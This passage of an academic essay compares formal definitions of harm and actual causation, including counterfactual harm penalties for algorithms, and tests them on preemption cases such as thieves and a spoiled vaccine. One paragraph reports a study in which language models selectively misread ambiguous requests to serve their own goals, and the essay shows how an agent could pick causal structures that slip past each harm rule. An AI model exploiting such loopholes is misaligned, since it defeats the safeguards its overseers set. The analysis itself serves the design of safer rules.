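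Their definition puts numbers on the counterfactual comparative account, which asks whether Bob would have been better off without the theft. The designer chooses a utility function U, which scores how well off the person is, and a default action ā to compare with the actual one. If an agent took action a in circumstances x and the result was y, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

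The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have led to, and P is the probability that it would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The "max" leaves out any outcome that would not have been better for the person. A matching formula for benefit counts the outcomes that would have been worse.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated, whereas half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues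 make an algorithm prefer treatment 1 by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the utility the algorithm maximises.

### Holding Eve's conduct fixed

Let A be 1 if Alice steals the clubs, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob still has them. Eve steals if and only if Alice doesn't, and Bob keeps his clubs only if neither steals them. Bob's utility equals B.

| | A | E | B |
|---|---|---|---|
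| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice leaves the clubs alone, and Eve responds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice leaves the clubs alone, and Eve acts as she actually did | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is that Alice leaves the clubs alone, the plain formula compares the first two rows. Bob's utility is 0 in both, so by this formula the theft did him no harm.

Richens and colleagues therefore add a path-specific version. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by stopping Eve from taking them. The new version blocks the indirect path by switching Alice's action to the default while leaving Eve's conduct as it was, which gives the third row. Bob's utility would have been 1 but was 0, so the theft harmed him by 1. The method also works for late preemption, where Eve reaches for the bag and finds it empty, if we block the path from Alice's success to Eve's failure.

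The difference matters when an algorithm in Alice's position maximises Bob's utility minus λ times the harm. Under the plain formula, stealing the clubs and leaving them alone both score 0, so the objective favours neither. Under the path-specific version, stealing scores −λ.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the penalised utility never picks an action if another offers at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on actual outcomes can guarantee this in every environment. But both theorems use the plain formula, so an agent that meets the guarantee could still steal Bob's clubs if Eve is waiting to steal them.

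### Which paths to block

Two further stories show that blocking the path through Eve isn't always right. In one, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal all of it. Alice steals $1 first, which deters Eve. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death.

The same equations describe both stories. If we score Bob's outcomes from 0 to 2, he actually gets 1, would have got 0 if Alice had done nothing, and would have got 2 if neither woman had interfered. The plain formula therefore gives a harm of 0 in both stories, and the path-specific version gives a harm of 1. Richens and colleagues judge that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not, in the relevant sense, by shooting him, so they use the path-specific version for the robbery and the plain formula for the shooting.

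They regard these as answers to different questions, one about the act in itself and the other about its overall effect. That is a reasonable account of how people talk about harm, but an algorithm has to be designed to answer a particular question, and the equations don't determine which one. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that a modeller who can choose the paths freely can tailor the result, and they call for a more principled way of choosing.

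### An actual cause and a default utility

Their own definition avoids choosing paths by using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which repeats the but-for question while holding chosen variables at their actual values. They put it in contrastive form. Doing x *rather than* x′ causes outcome o *rather than* o′ if x and o both occurred and, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, x′ would have led to o′. An act x with outcome o then harms someone if two clauses hold for some alternative x′:

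- **H1:** The person's utility in o is below a default utility d.
- **H2:** Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′ that would have been better for the person.

The act *strictly* harms the person if a third clause also holds:

- **H3:** With nothing held fixed, x′ would have left the person at least as well off as o did.

Their example of late preemption is the case Hanna discusses, in which a man, here Batman, dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. H means that he has a heart attack, C that the cannonball hits him, S that the heart attack kills him, K that the cannonball kills him, and D that he dies. Then S = H, K = C and not S, and D = S or K. His utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and the default utility is 1.

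1. Batman is dead, so his utility of 0 is below the default, and H1 holds.
2. The cannonball did not kill him, so K is actually 0. If we hold K at 0 and take away the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death rather than his survival, and H2 holds.
3. If we take away the heart attack and hold nothing fixed, the cannonball kills him. He is no worse off than he actually was, so H3 holds too.

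The heart attack strictly harmed him, but the cannonball didn't harm him, because he would have died without it whichever variables we hold fixed. The definition also counts Alice's theft as a strict harm, since Bob keeps his clubs if we hold Eve's conduct fixed.

Beckers and colleagues have automated systems in mind. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels nearby were about to kill everyone in it. In another, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver would need 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. Suppose his utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the other car.

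If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him. H2 holds because, if we hold fixed that the car didn't hit the other car, he would have been unhurt had it done nothing. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. The driver replies that the car could have warned him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, and we add a warning to the car's options, hitting the fence strictly harmed him.

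Both definitions handle the case of the coach who chokes a player more easily, because leaving the player alone is one of the coach's options and would have left the player unhurt. Neither definition depends on what the coach's temper would have led him to do instead.

Richens and colleagues reply to the rival definition with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer has a duty to rescue him but stays on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But suppose we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire. If the officer then attempts a rescue, the second doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. The officer therefore harmed him according to H1 and H2.

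This is a good objection, and it resembles the problem with the railway switch. Beckers and colleagues don't have to choose which variables to hold fixed, because they count an act as harmful if *any* choice gives a better outcome. That lets them identify the harm in Alice's theft, but it also makes them count a harm here, where there seems to be none.

### Two orders to fire

We can test the definitions on trumping by returning to the squad that shoots a prisoner when the major and the sergeant both shout "Fire!" Suppose each officer can shout "Fire!", shout "Hold your fire!" or say nothing, and the squad listens to the sergeant only if the major is silent. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) gives two officers similar options.

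The prisoner's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and the default utility is 1. Whether the major's order counts as harming the prisoner then depends on what we compare the order with.

| Alternative to the major's "Fire!" | Plain formula | Path-specific version | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | No harm by the major alone |
| "Hold your fire!" | 1 | 1 | Strict harm |
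| Silence, with a variable for whether the sergeant's order takes effect | 0 | 1 | Strict harm |

If the alternative to the major's order is silence, the squad obeys the sergeant and the prisoner still dies. The path-specific version doesn't help, because the only path runs directly from the major's order to the shooting. Beckers and colleagues' definition has nothing useful to hold fixed either. If silence is the only alternative in the model, the definition counts the two orders as harming the prisoner together.

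If the alternative is "Hold your fire!", the prisoner lives, and the major harmed him even under the plain formula. The sergeant still did no harm, since the squad would have obeyed the major whatever the sergeant shouted. The verdict on the major therefore depends on whether we compare his order with a different command or with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues' definition has an advantage here because it needs only one alternative that reveals the harm, so the modeller can include both alternatives. But if the squad responds only to "Fire!", then "Hold your fire!" makes no difference, and we get the results in the first row again.

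In the third row, we hold fixed that the sergeant's order has no effect. This works only if the squad disregards him. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine a corporal who checks whether the orders conflict and, if they don't, listens only to the sergeant, perhaps because the sergeant's dialect is clearer. In that case, we need a variable for whether the *major's* order takes effect, and the sergeant is the one who harmed the prisoner.

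Choosing "Hold your fire!" as the default action also has a drawback. If the major says nothing and the squad obeys the sergeant, the major's silence harms the prisoner by 1 compared with that default. This may be right for an officer with a duty to prevent the killing, but for someone without that duty it counts a failure to help as a harm. Richens and colleagues make a similar point with a story in which Alice doesn't give Bob any clubs. She harms him if she is a shop clerk and he has paid for them, but not if she is a friend who decides against giving him a present.

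### What the designer has to supply

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) compare someone who chooses a model's variables to a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer must be able to justify the model behind the argument. A definition of harm requires further choices, and each of them can bring back the verdict that Alice did Bob no harm.

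| Input | Choice that counts the theft as a harm | Choice that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Include whether Eve steals the clubs | Include only Alice's act and Bob's loss |
| Paths (Richens and colleagues) | Block the path through Eve | Leave every path open |
| Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Alice leaves the clubs alone | Alice steals them, as she usually does |
| Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) | Bob has his clubs | Bob has what he would have had without Alice |

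The mistakes in the last two rows are easy to make. "Default" suggests what normally happens, and if thieves like Eve are common, Bob would normally lose his clubs. If a designer therefore sets Bob's default utility at 0, that choice reintroduces the but-for test, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless.

Beckers and colleagues raise a similar problem for default actions. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so, by the formula, did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the baseline here should be no treatment. This answers the objection to the formula, but the designer still has to foresee which baseline each decision will need.

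Beckers and colleagues consider disagreement over defaults useful because it shows what people are really arguing about when they disagree about harm. This seems right for a court, where both sides can defend their models, but it is less reassuring when the company that builds a self-driving car also chooses the default.

### Later work on the 2022 definitions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) develop this approach further in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They examine how much an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour about the harm it expects to cause, relative to a baseline decision. They show that the behaviour sets limits on the expected harm but does not determine the exact amount, even if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions.

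The plain formula is difficult to apply because it compares two outcomes for the same person, and nobody can observe both. Suppose 80% of patients recover with a treatment, 50% recover without it, and the rest die. The patients who die after treatment might all have died anyway, or they might all have recovered without it. The expected harm could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2, and two agents that recommend the treatment equally often could have different beliefs about how much harm to expect.

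There is no such uncertainty about Alice if she knows that Eve is waiting. Bob loses his clubs either way, so by the plain formula the harm she expects to cause is zero. Learning more about her beliefs would not help, because the formula itself fails to count the harm.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for harm to algorithms that learn a series of decisions. In its example, four patients each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and reduces that share to a quarter.

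Their method needs a reference action, such as medication, and an assumption about how closely each patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. Data can't reveal the correlation, so they recommend trying a range of values. Their measure compares the full effects of the two actions without blocking any path, so by that measure Alice's theft would also do no harm.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection, using three hypothetical options for a patient with latent tuberculosis.

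| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 are cured, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics; 1/6 are cured without side effects |

The outcomes, ranked from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, but at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and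 then back to no treatment.

The example contains no backup cause, so this objection is not about preemption. The circle arises because Sawant and Stensrud's measure counts how many patients are worse off but not how much worse off they are, and because the baseline changes from one comparison to the next. Richens and colleagues' penalised utility gives each option a single score, so it can't produce a circle as long as the default action stays the same.

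Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare the average utility of each option, which also rules out circles. But Bob's utility is 0 whether or not Alice steals his clubs, so the theft doesn't count as harm under this comparison either.

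## What each repaired rule still lets through

Every repair to the but-for test works for some kinds of backup cause and fails for others. We can see how this affects a rule against causing harm by keeping the harm and the culprit the same and changing only the backup.

A cold store holds a batch of vaccine that spoils after one minute without cooling. Nina and Karl, working separately, both want to destroy the vaccine. In each version, Nina's act stops the cooling at noon, and the vaccine spoils at 12:01.

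- In the early version, Karl plans to cut the power line at 12:02. He sees Nina cut it at noon and goes home.
- In the late version, Karl doesn't see Nina. He cuts the line at 12:02, when it is already dead and the vaccine has already spoiled.
- In the trumping version, nobody touches the line. Nina and Karl each send the store's controller a command to shut down. It reads both at noon and obeys Nina's, because her account is the senior one. Without hers, it would have obeyed Karl's.

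The late version works only because the vaccine spoils so quickly. If it took six hours to spoil, Karl's cut would help keep the power off for most of that time, and mending Nina's cut would not restore the cooling. Karl would then have a good claim to be a cause too, like Billy when he holds open the door that Suzy pushed.

The table shows whether each test counts Nina as a cause of the spoiling, and where it also counts Karl.

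| Test | Early | Late | Trumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No | No |
| Stepwise dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Hastening | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quasi-dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Karl too |
| Influence without chains | Yes, unless Karl would correct any change | Yes, unless Karl would correct any change | Yes, if she could have sent a different command |
| Influence with chains | Yes | Yes, unless Karl would correct any change | Yes, if she could have sent a different command |
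| Modified Halpern–Pearl, coarse variables | Only as part of a cause, and Karl too | Only as part of a cause, and Karl too | Only as part of a cause, and Karl too |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl, fine variables | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model says that Karl's command had no effect |

### How the tests reach these answers

In the early and late versions, the vaccine would have spoiled at 12:03 without Nina's cut. We can treat that as the same event happening two minutes later. In the trumping version, it would have spoiled at 12:01 even without her command. So the but-for test doesn't count her as a cause in any of the three versions.

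Under stepwise dependence, Nina is a cause in the early version. Her cut is why the line is dead at 12:00:30, and by then Karl has gone home, so the spoiling depends on the line being dead. The late version has no such link, because Karl is still coming and restoring the power at 12:00:30 would have saved the vaccine for only two minutes. The trumping version has no link either, because if Nina's command had vanished before noon, the controller would have obeyed Karl's.

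By the hastening test, Nina is a cause in the early and late versions, since in both she made the vaccine spoil two minutes sooner. In the trumping version she didn't change when it spoiled, so by this test she is not a cause.

Quasi-dependence tests each act as if no rival were present. Nina's cut would then have made the difference in the early and late versions, and so would her command in the trumping version. But Karl's command would also have made the difference if he had been the only sender, so it counts as a cause too. His cut in the late version doesn't count, because it came after the vaccine had spoiled.

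Cutting the power harms the vaccine by removing something that protected it, and in such cases quasi-dependence often has no process to compare. But Lewis allowed in *Causation as Influence* that we can sometimes say where the missing events would have been. Here we can, because the current would have been in the line and the cooling in the store.

The influence test usually gives the right answer in the early and late versions. If Nina had cut the line half a minute later, the vaccine would have spoiled half a minute later, whereas the same change to Karl's plans would have made no difference. In the trumping version, the vaccine would have survived if Nina had told the controller to keep running, and the controller would have ignored the same command from Karl. But if the controller accepts only the command "shut down", no change to Nina's message would have saved the vaccine.

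With coarse variables, the model includes only what Nina did, what Karl did or was ready to do, and whether the vaccine spoiled. In all three versions, either person is enough to spoil the vaccine, so under the modified definition the two together are the cause. With fine variables, we can hold fixed that Karl didn't cut the line (early), that his cut interrupted no current (late), or that his command had no effect (trumping). The vaccine then survives without Nina's act, so she is a cause and Karl is not.

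*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm for this kind of calculation. It also assigns each cause a degree of responsibility, equal to one divided by the number of variables we have to change or hold fixed. Suzy's throw scores ½ because we change her throw and hold Billy's miss fixed. Nina would also score ½ in the early version, whereas someone with no rival would score 1. A penalty based on this score would be lower for Nina because Karl had been there, even though he went home without doing anything.

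The last entry in the table is the least secure. Halpern describes a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. In the simplest model, each is part of the cause. A second model adds a variable for the match starting a fire without lightning, and the forest burns if lightning strikes or this variable is 1. The forest burns in the same circumstances as before, but now the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of one. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the added variable shows what the modeller cares about.

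A rule is worrying if its verdict depends on which variables we put in the model. We can clear Karl of causing the shutdown by adding a variable for whether his command works without Nina's, or clear Nina by adding one for whether her command works without his. In both models, the store shuts down under the same conditions, so we have to find out how the controller works to choose between them.

If each sender can also tell the controller to keep running, we don't need the extra variable, just as we didn't when the major could order a retreat. *What caused what?* (2017) uses a different measure of causation but also finds that the major's order is the only cause when the officers have a similar option.

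### The neuroscientist who did nothing

According to the table, influence without chains can fail in early preemption. Lewis illustrates this with a story by Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he is going to do what she wants, and does nothing. If she had seen anything else, she would have taken control of his brain and produced exactly the same behaviour.

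Jones's initial brain state caused what he did. But if it had been different, he would have behaved the same way, so the state did not influence his behaviour.

In his solution, Lewis considers Jones's brain state just after the neuroscientist has read it but before she would have taken control, together with her decision about whether to intervene.

| Situation at that moment | Could a different initial brain state have led to it? | What Jones does |
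|---|---|---|
| Jones is set on the desired act, and she stays out | This is what happened | The desired act |
| Jones is set on something else, and she is about to step in | Yes | The desired act |
| Jones is set on something else, and she stays out | No | Something else |

The initial brain state influences the situation at that moment, because a different state would have led to the second row. The situation influences the behaviour, because the third row would have led to different behaviour. But no initial state leads to the third row, so the initial state doesn't directly influence the behaviour. Lewis therefore needs a chain of these two steps to make Jones's initial state a cause of what he did.

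Jovanović agrees that this is early preemption but objects to including the neuroscientist's decision in the chain, because the decision would then be one of the causes of the behaviour and the case would look like joint causation. We can avoid this by using only Jones's brain state as the link and holding fixed that the neuroscientist doesn't intervene.

The cold store case can have the same structure. Suppose Nina sets a timer at 11:50 to cut the line at noon. Karl wants the vaccine to spoil at exactly 12:01, so he checks the timer at 11:55. If it had shown any other time, he would have disconnected it at 11:58 and cut the line himself at noon. It shows noon, so he leaves. Whatever time Nina had chosen, the vaccine would have spoiled at 12:01, so a rule that tests for influence without chains permits what she did. If the rule includes chains, the timer's setting at 11:56 links her act to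 the spoiling, because the setting depends on what she did and, with Karl gone, determines when the vaccine spoils.

Lewis's appeal to chains of dependence fails if the backup never stops watching. Jovanović compares two stories that critics have used against Lewis. In Schaffer's, Pam presses a button that electrocutes Vic, while Bob watches the signal and stands ready to deliver the same shock at the same moment if she is even a millisecond late. Her button would not have worked any earlier, so no change to her pressing it would have changed the shock. Jovanović argues that there is still a chain, because once Bob has seen the signal pass, the shock depends on the signal in the rest of the wire.

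The other story is Hall's Smart Rock. Billy throws a rock that has sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. If Suzy's rock went even slightly off course, Billy's would break the bottle at the same time and in the same way. It monitors her rock until the bottle breaks, so no earlier moment can serve as a link between her throw and the breaking. This is late preemption, and the influence rule fails to count her throw as a cause, with or without chains.

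One might object that any real device needs time to react, so there must be a last moment after which it can't intervene. Jovanović concedes that this is somewhat plausible but replies that an analysis of causation should also work under different physical laws. The objection is stronger when we are writing a rule for actual cold stores. But the rule would then depend on the last few milliseconds of a machine's reaction time, which are hardly the reason Nina is guilty.

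### Which version would Nina choose?

Suppose Nina wants to destroy the vaccine without breaking a rule against causing it to spoil. If the rule uses the but-for test, it permits all three versions. A rule based on stepwise dependence forbids the early version but permits the late one, where her act is the same and only Karl's plans differ. If that rule also forbids hastening the harm, she can send a command instead of cutting the line. To get around a rule based on influence, she needs a controller that accepts only "shut down".

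So if we repair the rule for one pattern, she can switch to another. She doesn't have to wait for a suitable rival, because she can be her own backup, like Ann with her two poisons. She can cut the line at noon and schedule a second cut for 12:02. Neither cut breaks the rule under stepwise dependence.

Some evidence suggests that automated agents look for gaps in their instructions. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports experiments in which language models received an ambiguous request that conflicted with a goal they already had, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible. The models selectively misread the request to serve that goal. Nina's rule is incomplete rather than ambiguous, but an agent that looks for convenient readings might also look for convenient backups.

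Quasi-dependence and the modified definition with fine-grained variables can count Nina as a cause in all three versions. Quasi-dependence also counts Karl's ignored command as a cause. That is a serious fault in a theory of causation but much less serious in a prohibition, since we want to forbid him to send the command anyway. Both tests still have gaps in other cases.

Nina could get round the quasi-dependence rule by stopping a rescue. Suppose the cooling has already failed and a repair van is on its way. She blocks the road, and Karl is waiting further along to do the same. The vaccine would have spoiled without her roadblock, so the spoilage doesn't depend on it. There is also no obvious process from the roadblock to the vaccine to compare with others, because the roadblock works by keeping the van from arriving.

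The modified definition can fail to count the acts of people who follow orders as causes. Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, object that it gives implausible results in simple cases. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* quotes one of their cases, in which a gang leader orders his followers to join him in a murder. They all shoot the victim at once, and any one shot would have been fatal. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so his act passes the but-for test. If a follower had not fired, the leader's shot would still have killed the victim, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that. The follower's shot is not part of a larger cause either, because the leader's act is a cause by itself and the definition excludes anything unnecessary.

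Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". Beckers agrees that it counts against the definition and offers another under which the followers are also causes. He also describes two gunmen who shoot a prisoner at the same time, the second with a gun that someone else loaded for him. Under the modified definition, the loader is part of a cause if the second gunman decides for himself whether to fire, but not if he always fires when the first does. So an agent bound by that definition could join in a harm without counting as a cause by always obeying the ringleader, or could help by supplying someone who does.

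Khan and colleagues think problems like these come from the way researchers construct definitions. Researchers test a definition on a handful of textbook examples, adjust it and repeat, a method that another group has named "Textbook Example Guided Analysis Refinement". Khan and colleagues say the definitions still have problems after several rounds of revision. They instead work with a narrower class of cases and look only for the primary cause, the action that started the process that finally produced the effect.

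A rule against being the primary cause of harm can miss a cause that the but-for test would have caught. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe bursts at 5 seconds, and the core heats up by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, the rate rises to 100 degrees a second, and the core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The primary cause is the failure of the cooling system. But if the pipe had not burst, the core would have heated by only 55 degrees a second after that failure, and would have reached 555 degrees by 26 seconds, when the example ends. Khan and colleagues don't deny that there are other causes, which they leave for later work, but a rule against being the primary cause would permit someone to burst the pipe.

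### Forbidding whatever any test catches

We could instead forbid an act if any of the tests counts it as a cause of harm, but this rule would also forbid acts that only one test counts as a cause, even when that test is wrong. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that nobody has found a universal definition of actual causation, and that some authors therefore prefer a pluralist approach. But a pluralist can use different tests for different questions, and doesn't have to accept every test's positive answers.

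Suppose a technician lowers the temperature in the store before noon, so that the vaccine lasts ten seconds longer. The combined rule forbids this because she has influenced when the vaccine spoils. If omissions can be causes, the rule also forbids her to leave the temperature alone, because the vaccine then spoils ten seconds sooner than if she had lowered it, which counts under the hastening test. She therefore can't obey the rule. If we exclude omissions, she can obey it only by leaving the temperature alone and letting the vaccine spoil sooner.

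Bennett's distinction between delaying a fire and causing it does not solve this. We could use it to say that the technician affected only the time of the spoiling, but the same is true of Nina in the late version. If we ignore differences in time, the hastening test no longer counts her as a cause.

The combined rule also forbids some attempts to prevent harm, as the rule built from chains did when Black tried to save his friend from a shock. Suppose a guard at the cold store locks the main switch room, and Nina cuts the power from another room. Locking the room caused her to use the other switch, which caused the vaccine to spoil. The modified definition gives the same result if we hold fixed that she didn't use the main switch, so the combined rule forbids the guard from locking the room.

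We could add exceptions for people who delay a harm or try to prevent it. But many of the verdicts would then come from the exceptions, which would depend on what people did and why.

### Naming acts or aims instead

Someone might reply that the rule should leave causation out and name those things directly, by forbidding certain kinds of act, such as cutting the power line or sending a shutdown command. Nina breaks that rule in all three versions, and Karl breaks it in the late and trumping versions. Nina can also tell before she acts whether she would break it, without knowing who else is nearby or what they would do.

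A list of acts covers both too much and too little. It forbids an engineer to switch off an empty store for maintenance, but it permits Nina to drain the coolant unless the list includes that too. More general terms such as "destroy" or "disable" would cover the coolant, but they mean causing a certain result, so the problem of preemption returns. Even "cut the power" has this problem, because in the late version Karl severed a line that carried no power.

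A rule about aims would forbid doing anything in order to spoil the vaccine. It covers the coolant case and exempts the engineer, the technician and the guard. It applies to Nina whatever Karl is planning. It also applies to Karl, even in the early preemption version, if he has taken some step towards cutting the line.

A rule against aiming at harm still permits harm that someone foresees without aiming at it. Suppose a contractor cuts the line to save on electricity, knowing that the vaccine will spoil. He would be just as happy if it survived, so he doesn't break the rule. We could extend the rule to people who know that their act will spoil the vaccine, but a contractor who has heard about Karl could answer that it was going to spoil anyway. To reject that excuse, we need to explain what makes his act, and not Karl's, the one that spoils it. Aims are also harder to establish than acts,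 especially when the agent knows which answer will clear him.

A rule about acts and another about aims may still work better together than any single test in the table for telling Nina what not to do, but they won't settle who should pay for the vaccine. In the late version, Nina and Karl both cut the line to destroy the batch, but only Nina's cut spoiled it. If the owner wants compensation from the person who did the damage, a court still needs a test of causation.
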